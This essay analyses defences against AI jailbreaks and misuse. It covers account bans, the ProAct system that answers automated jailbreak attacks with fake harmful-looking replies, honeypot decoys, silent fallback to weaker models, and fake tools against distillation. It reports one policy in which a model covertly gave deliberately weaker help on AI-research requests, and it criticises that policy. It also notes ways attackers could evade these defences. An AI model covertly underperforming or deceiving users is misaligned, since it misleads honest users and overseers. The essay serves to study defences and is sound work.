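One correct answer about biology could do far more harm than a million answers copied in bulk. But when novices are trying to make a known pathogen, OpenAI is less worried about a single answer that gets past one of its defences. It hypothesises that they would need repeated help, adapted to their own problems, over many steps, so it relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to slow them down.

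If OpenAI is right, this is an argument against A, because 280 answers over 14 days would give the novice the repeated help he needs. OpenAI can tolerate occasionally failing to block an answer because it expects to block the next ones. Under C, only about one account in 70 would get two or more answers before the ban.

The same reasoning limits how long a company can safely take to respond. The hypothetical company in Clymer and colleagues' safety case promises to correct a dangerous weakness within a month. In their example simulation, annual risk passes the acceptable level three months after a universal jailbreak appears, because novices need a long time to make use of it. A deliberate 14-day delay would fit within those three months, but it would use up time the company needs for weaknesses it can't fix sooner. Clymer and colleagues also warn that a month would be too slow if the jailbreak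 let someone cause serious harm in a few days, and that it is hard to make their kind of safety case when a small number of requests is enough to cause such harm.

An expert who is stuck on one step may be such a case. He could reword the same question and send it from several accounts. With seven accounts under C, he can collect 21 flags before he loses them all. If the classifier catches 95% of his requests, there is a 66% chance (1 − 0.95²¹) that it misses at least one before then. If it catches 99%, the chance falls to 19%. A faster ban hardly helps against him, because he may have his answer before the first account closes. The company has to improve the classifier or make accounts harder to get.

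## Replacing a refusal with a false or weaker answer

Refusing a request shows the attacker that he failed, but answering it to hide the detection gives him what he wanted. A company could avoid both problems by sending a reply that looks like a successful jailbreak but contains nothing useful, much as a game can make a detected cheater's shots harmless while letting him keep firing. Researchers have proposed several systems that do this. AI companies already use a milder version, in which a weaker model answers the request.

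### How ProAct writes a false answer

Zhao and colleagues propose ProAct, a defence against automated attacks such as PAIR, which revise a prompt until a judge model rates the reply as a successful jailbreak. If the judge wrongly rates ProAct's reply as a success, the program stops searching and reports a jailbreak that didn't happen.

ProAct checks whether the protected model has refused, and sends any answer to the user unchanged. If the model has refused, the checker passes the topic, in no more than five words, to a second model called the defender, which writes a harmless reply that looks harmful. A third model, the surrogate evaluator, then judges whether the reply seems to contain detailed harmful information. If the reply fails, the defender tries again using the evaluator's reasons, until a reply passes or the attempts run out. ProAct then sends the last version to the user in place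 of the refusal.

Many of these replies contain no instructions a person could read. Zhao and colleagues show the defender an example reply that agrees to help, claims the instructions are encoded as emoji, and gives a web address for decoding them. The emoji contain no instructions. Others use Morse code, or Base64 and hexadecimal, which are standard ways to write computer data as ordinary characters.

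The company's aim is to produce as many replies as possible that the attacker's judge considers harmful but that are really harmless. In symbols, it looks for the system T that gives the highest value of

E[S_j(T(p)) × (1 − S_g(T(p)))]

Here p is one of the attacker's prompts and T(p) is the system's reply. S_j is 1 if the attacker's judge rates the reply as harmful and 0 if not. S_g is 1 if the reply really is harmful and 0 if not. E is the average over all the attacker's prompts. A convincing false answer scores 1 × 1 = 1, a refusal scores 0 × 1 = 0, and a real jailbreak scores 1 × 0 = 0.

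This formula gives a refusal the same score as a real jailbreak, although a refusal is much safer. ProAct also has no step that checks whether a false answer is harmless. The evaluator only checks whether the answer looks harmful, and has the defender add more convincing detail if it doesn't. Zhao and colleagues rely on the defender's prompt, and on showing the defender only the topic, to keep real instructions out. That is probably enough when the detail is a string of emoji, but less likely to be enough if a capable defender writes plausible chemistry.

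### Results against four attacks

Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models, ranging from small open-weight ones to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, against four automated attacks. PAIR, TAP and DAGR look for a single prompt that works, while X-Teaming spreads its request over a whole conversation. The harmful requests came from four standard collections, with 100 each from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AIR-Bench, and 50 from AdvBench.

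ProAct's effect varied greatly between attacks. An attack's success rate is the share of harmful requests for which it is scored as having obtained a harmful answer. On HarmBench, ProAct cut PAIR's success rate against the model Qwen-7B from 57% to 3%. Against the same model, X-Teaming's rate fell only from 100% to 52%. The table averages each attack's results over all 24 combinations of model and collection.

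| Attack | Average success without ProAct | With ProAct |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 34% | 0.6% |
| TAP | 42% | 4% |
| DAGR | 78% | 21% |
| X-Teaming | 85% | 42% |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 94%, is its best single result. The average reduction was 43 percentage points. ProAct brought the success rate below 5% in 48 of the 96 combinations, but the rate was already below 5% without ProAct in 18 combinations. The weakest results include X-Teaming against Llama-8B on JailbreakBench, where the rate fell only from 79% to 69%.

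The best evidence that false answers work better than refusals comes from the larger GPT-OSS test, which used all 3,817 AIR-Bench requests. X-Teaming succeeded 88.7% of the time without a defence, 86.6% with a filter that refused malicious requests, and 29.7% when ProAct was added to the filter. On the sample of 100 AIR-Bench requests, ProAct alone had reduced the rate to 11%, so the smaller test probably made ProAct look more effective than it is.

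It is also unclear how Zhao and colleagues counted successes. They took the success rates from the attack programs' own reports, but a program that ProAct has fooled would report a success. They must have removed these false successes, but the paper doesn't explain how.

### Attackers who expect a false answer

GPT-4.1-mini, the attacker and judge in these tests, also ran ProAct's own components, so ProAct could test its false answers on the same model it had to fool. This doesn't explain the whole effect, because a stronger judge also gave the false answers high scores. In a separate test of 100 false answers, GPT-5 gave them an average of 4.52 out of 5 for how fully they complied with the harmful request, compared with 4.80 from GPT-4.1-mini. Better models also write better false answers. The attack success rate fell from 35% to 19% when GPT-5 replaced the small model GPT-4.1-nano as the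 defender.

But nobody had warned these judges that an answer might be false, and Zhao and colleagues report no test of ProAct against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could tell his judge to count any encoded answer as a failure, and he would then learn from the emoji that his attempt had failed, just as he would from a refusal.

Research on network security suggests that a warning can make traps much easier for attackers to recognise. Defenders set up decoy computers, called honeypots, to attract intruders, some of which are now AI agents. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attacking agent that correctly identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its prompt described what to look for, and 19% when it didn't. But *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised.

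ProAct also does nothing about a request that the model answers, unless a separate filter catches it. Suppose an attacker sends 100 harmful requests and the company catches 95, returning a false answer to each. On average, 91% of ProAct's answers passed as successful with the surrogate evaluator. At that rate, the attacker's judge would mark about 86 of the 95 false answers as successes, giving him 91 apparent successes, of which five are real. If he tests them in random order, he will need about 15 tries on average to find a real one.

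False answers waste about two weeks of his time if each attempt takes a day in a laboratory, but only a quarter of an hour if he can check an answer in a minute. They therefore work best against someone who can't judge the answers he gets, or against a program that stops at its first apparent success. With these numbers, such a program would stop at a false answer about 95% of the time.

### Decoys that keep the attacker talking

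Other researchers use false answers to prolong a conversation. In *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025), a separate "bait model" adds a vague decoy and a follow-up question to the protected model's safe reply. The decoy is relevant to the request but gives no usable instructions. An attacker who responds reveals more about what he wants, and an honest user can explain his request.

The same paper proposes scoring decoys on how attractive they look to an attacker and on whether they contain dangerous information that someone could use directly. ProAct could run a check like the second one before it sends a reply.

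*HoneyTrap* (2026) divides the work among four AI agents. One gives ambiguous replies to slow the attacker down, and another keeps the attacker engaged with replies that seem useful but avoid the question. This could wear out a person who types every message. A program can keep going longer, though each extra turn still costs its owner money.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* describes a system that plants decoys in a web application. It waits until it has confirmed that a visitor is an attacker, then sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, so that even a successful attack damages only the copy. Isolating the copy doesn't make it less realistic. An AI company has a harder task, because an answer about a toxin can't be both fully realistic and harmless.

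### Answers from a weaker model

A company that passes flagged requests to a weaker model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, deceives users less than one that gives false answers, and may not deceive them at all. At first, OpenAI did not tell many users when this happened. In a forum post quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, it said it planned to add notices to all its Codex products, with a link for users to verify their identity. API customers would get an error message instead.

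Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that by April 2026 the notice appeared in the command-line program and the app. Vaughan also found dozens of reports from developers whose legitimate work had triggered the switch. After repeated flags, OpenAI could send all of an account's requests to the weaker model until the user joined its programme for verified users or the restriction ended. But the customer who had found GPT-5.2's name in his logs wrote in *Ask HN* (2026) that the switching came back after he verified his identity.

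Anthropic tells users each time it switches models, including when its newer Opus 5.5 model falls back to Opus 5 for some biology requests. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead and they can edit the message. Anthropic warns that its classifiers also scan files and search results, so text the user never wrote can cause a switch.

The weaker model may be nearly as good as the one it replaces. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes them as the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with 20.9% of its attempts falling back to Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% by itself. Such a switch would make little difference to an honest programmer, or to an attacker with an ordinary programming task. The company therefore has to choose a fallback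 model that is much weaker at the dangerous task, or one that will refuse it.

The switches also affect people with no dangerous purpose. The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that switches occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. According to Silicon Canals, the biology classifiers initially sent routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer to Opus 4.8. Because Anthropic showed users when a switch happened, they could complain and check important answers elsewhere.

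Without a notice, some users would not know anything had changed. The OpenAI customer did notice, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not easily tell whether Fable 5 or a weaker model was answering them. A silent switch might therefore fool an attacker for a while, but it could also lead an honest researcher to publish test results for the wrong model.

### Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5

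Anthropic briefly went further with Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. When the model detected requests related to building advanced AI models, it gave deliberately less effective help without telling the user. Anthropic mentioned this only in the 319-page system card, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

According to the original card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic could modify the prompt, make a small adjustment to the model through extra training, or use steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

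Anthropic's reason for secrecy was similar to Riot's. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust enough takes time. It said it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. This is a serious argument for secrecy because honest users would benefit too. If attackers can see where a safeguard begins, the company may have to block a wider range of requests around the dangerous ones, including more harmless ones.

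Critics attacked the policy immediately. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "secret sabotage", and the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called it appalling. Some critics were AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. According to Goldman, they expected a tool either to do what they asked or to tell them it wouldn't.

Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but made it visible. According to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, which fits its original argument.

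The 0.03% figure understates the policy's damage. Out of a million requests a day, the policy would affect 300. If the model also answered 5% of requests poorly by mistake (an invented rate), that would add 50,000 poor answers, and fewer than one poor answer in 150 would be deliberate. But because nobody could tell which ones were deliberate, an AI researcher whose code failed could no longer assume that the model had made a mistake, especially since Anthropic was weakening answers in that field.

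The policy lasted only about a day, too short to show whether hidden limits would have slowed Anthropic's competitors. The episode does show that a company may be unable to keep such a policy once its customers learn of it. Anthropic had disclosed that the limits existed but not when they applied, much as Riot admits that it delays some bans without naming the accounts. Players accept this from Riot more easily, partly because an honest player whom Riot never flags still gets the game he expects, while under hidden limits a customer whose honest work touches a restricted subject gets a worse product and no explanation.

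### Fake tools against bulk copying

Deception may do less harm to honest users when it targets people who copy a model's answers in bulk. In its February 2026 report on that practice, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make answers less useful for training other models without making the service worse for legitimate customers, but it did not explain how they would work.

A leak the following month revealed one method. Anthropic confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it had accidentally published part of the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. alex000kim (2026) found a setting in the code that sends Anthropic's server a request to silently add fake tools to the model's instructions. Tools are functions the model can call, such as one that opens a file. Somebody who records the traffic to train a competing model would record the fake tools too, and the copied model might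 learn to call functions that don't exist.

Most honest customers would never see these descriptions, because they want the program Claude writes rather than a record of its instructions. This makes fake tools much easier to justify than a false answer to a question. Fake tools are also easier to defeat once somebody knows about them, because a copier can remove them from the data before training. The code doesn't show how often Anthropic used the setting or whether it spoiled anybody's training data.

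Anthropic uses hidden measures against copying. It also now openly blocks requests that try to extract the internal reasoning of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and doesn't pass them to a weaker model.

### What a wrong flag costs an honest user

Zhao and colleagues claim that ProAct has no effect on a model's usefulness, but their test could hardly have detected one. They used IFEval, a benchmark of harmless tasks that checks whether a model follows instructions on things such as length and format. ProAct acts only when a model refuses, and those tasks are unlikely to trigger refusals. To measure how ProAct affects honest users, they would have needed harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about an overdose.

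Suppose honest users send a company a million requests a day and its system wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them, or 1,000 requests. Suppose attackers also send 500 harmful requests a day and the system catches 95% of them, or 475. More than two-thirds of the flagged requests would then come from honest users.

The harm to these users depends on what the company sends them. Suppose that on 5% of the 1,000 questions, the weaker model gives a wrong answer where the stronger one would have given a correct one. Suppose also that users act on 20% of wrong answers without checking them, or on 5% if a notice tells them a weaker model replied. These rates are all invented.

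| Reply to the 1,000 honest requests | Wrong answers a day | Times a user acts on one |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker model, with a notice | 50 | 2.5 |
| Weaker model, without a notice | 50 | 10 |
| False answer | 1,000 | 200 |

The 1,000 users who are refused an answer know it and can look elsewhere. False answers mislead users 200 times a day, or 73,000 times a year. If one of the misled users is a nurse whose patient has overdosed, that single false answer could be worse than the inconvenience of all the refusals.

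The false answers ProAct actually produces would probably mislead fewer people, because a nurse who receives a string of emoji will realise that something is wrong. But an attacker who reads the reply himself will realise it too. If the company makes its false answers convincing enough to fool him, they will also fool honest users who know no more about the subject than he does.

The company can deceive fewer honest users by waiting for more evidence. If each user sends 20 requests a day, a million daily requests come from 50,000 users. Suppose the company openly refuses each user's first two flagged requests in a week and sends false answers only from the third. About 20 of the 50,000 honest users would reach a third flag that week. If the company deceived people from the first flag, it would send honest users 7,000 false answers a week. Because false flags cluster, the true number of users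 reaching a third flag would be higher than 20, but still far below 7,000.

### A false answer or a ban

By the third flag, the company could ban the account instead of giving false answers. The choice then depends on which would delay the attacker longer. In the earlier example, he needed two days to replace a banned account. If he has to try about 15 apparent successes before he finds a real one, and each attempt takes an hour, false answers delay him by about 15 hours, so a ban is better. If each attempt takes a day, they delay him by about 15 days, and deception looks better.

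However, an attacker who keeps his account can keep sending requests. If he sends 20 a day, he gets one real answer a day from the 5% that the classifier misses, mixed with about 17 convincing false ones. After a ban, he gets nothing until he has a new account. The company could limit both risks by deceiving him for a few days, restricting the number of requests he can send, and then banning him.

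This approach makes most sense against a novice who can't check an answer and has to spend days trying it out. But a false answer can be dangerous for the same reason. A novice who follows a convincing but false recipe may mix the wrong chemicals and injure himself or his neighbours, and the company's own system will have written the recipe. A false answer about copying software carries much less risk. For weapons and poisons, the company would have to make sure that its false instructions are safe to follow, which it doesn't have to do if it refuses.
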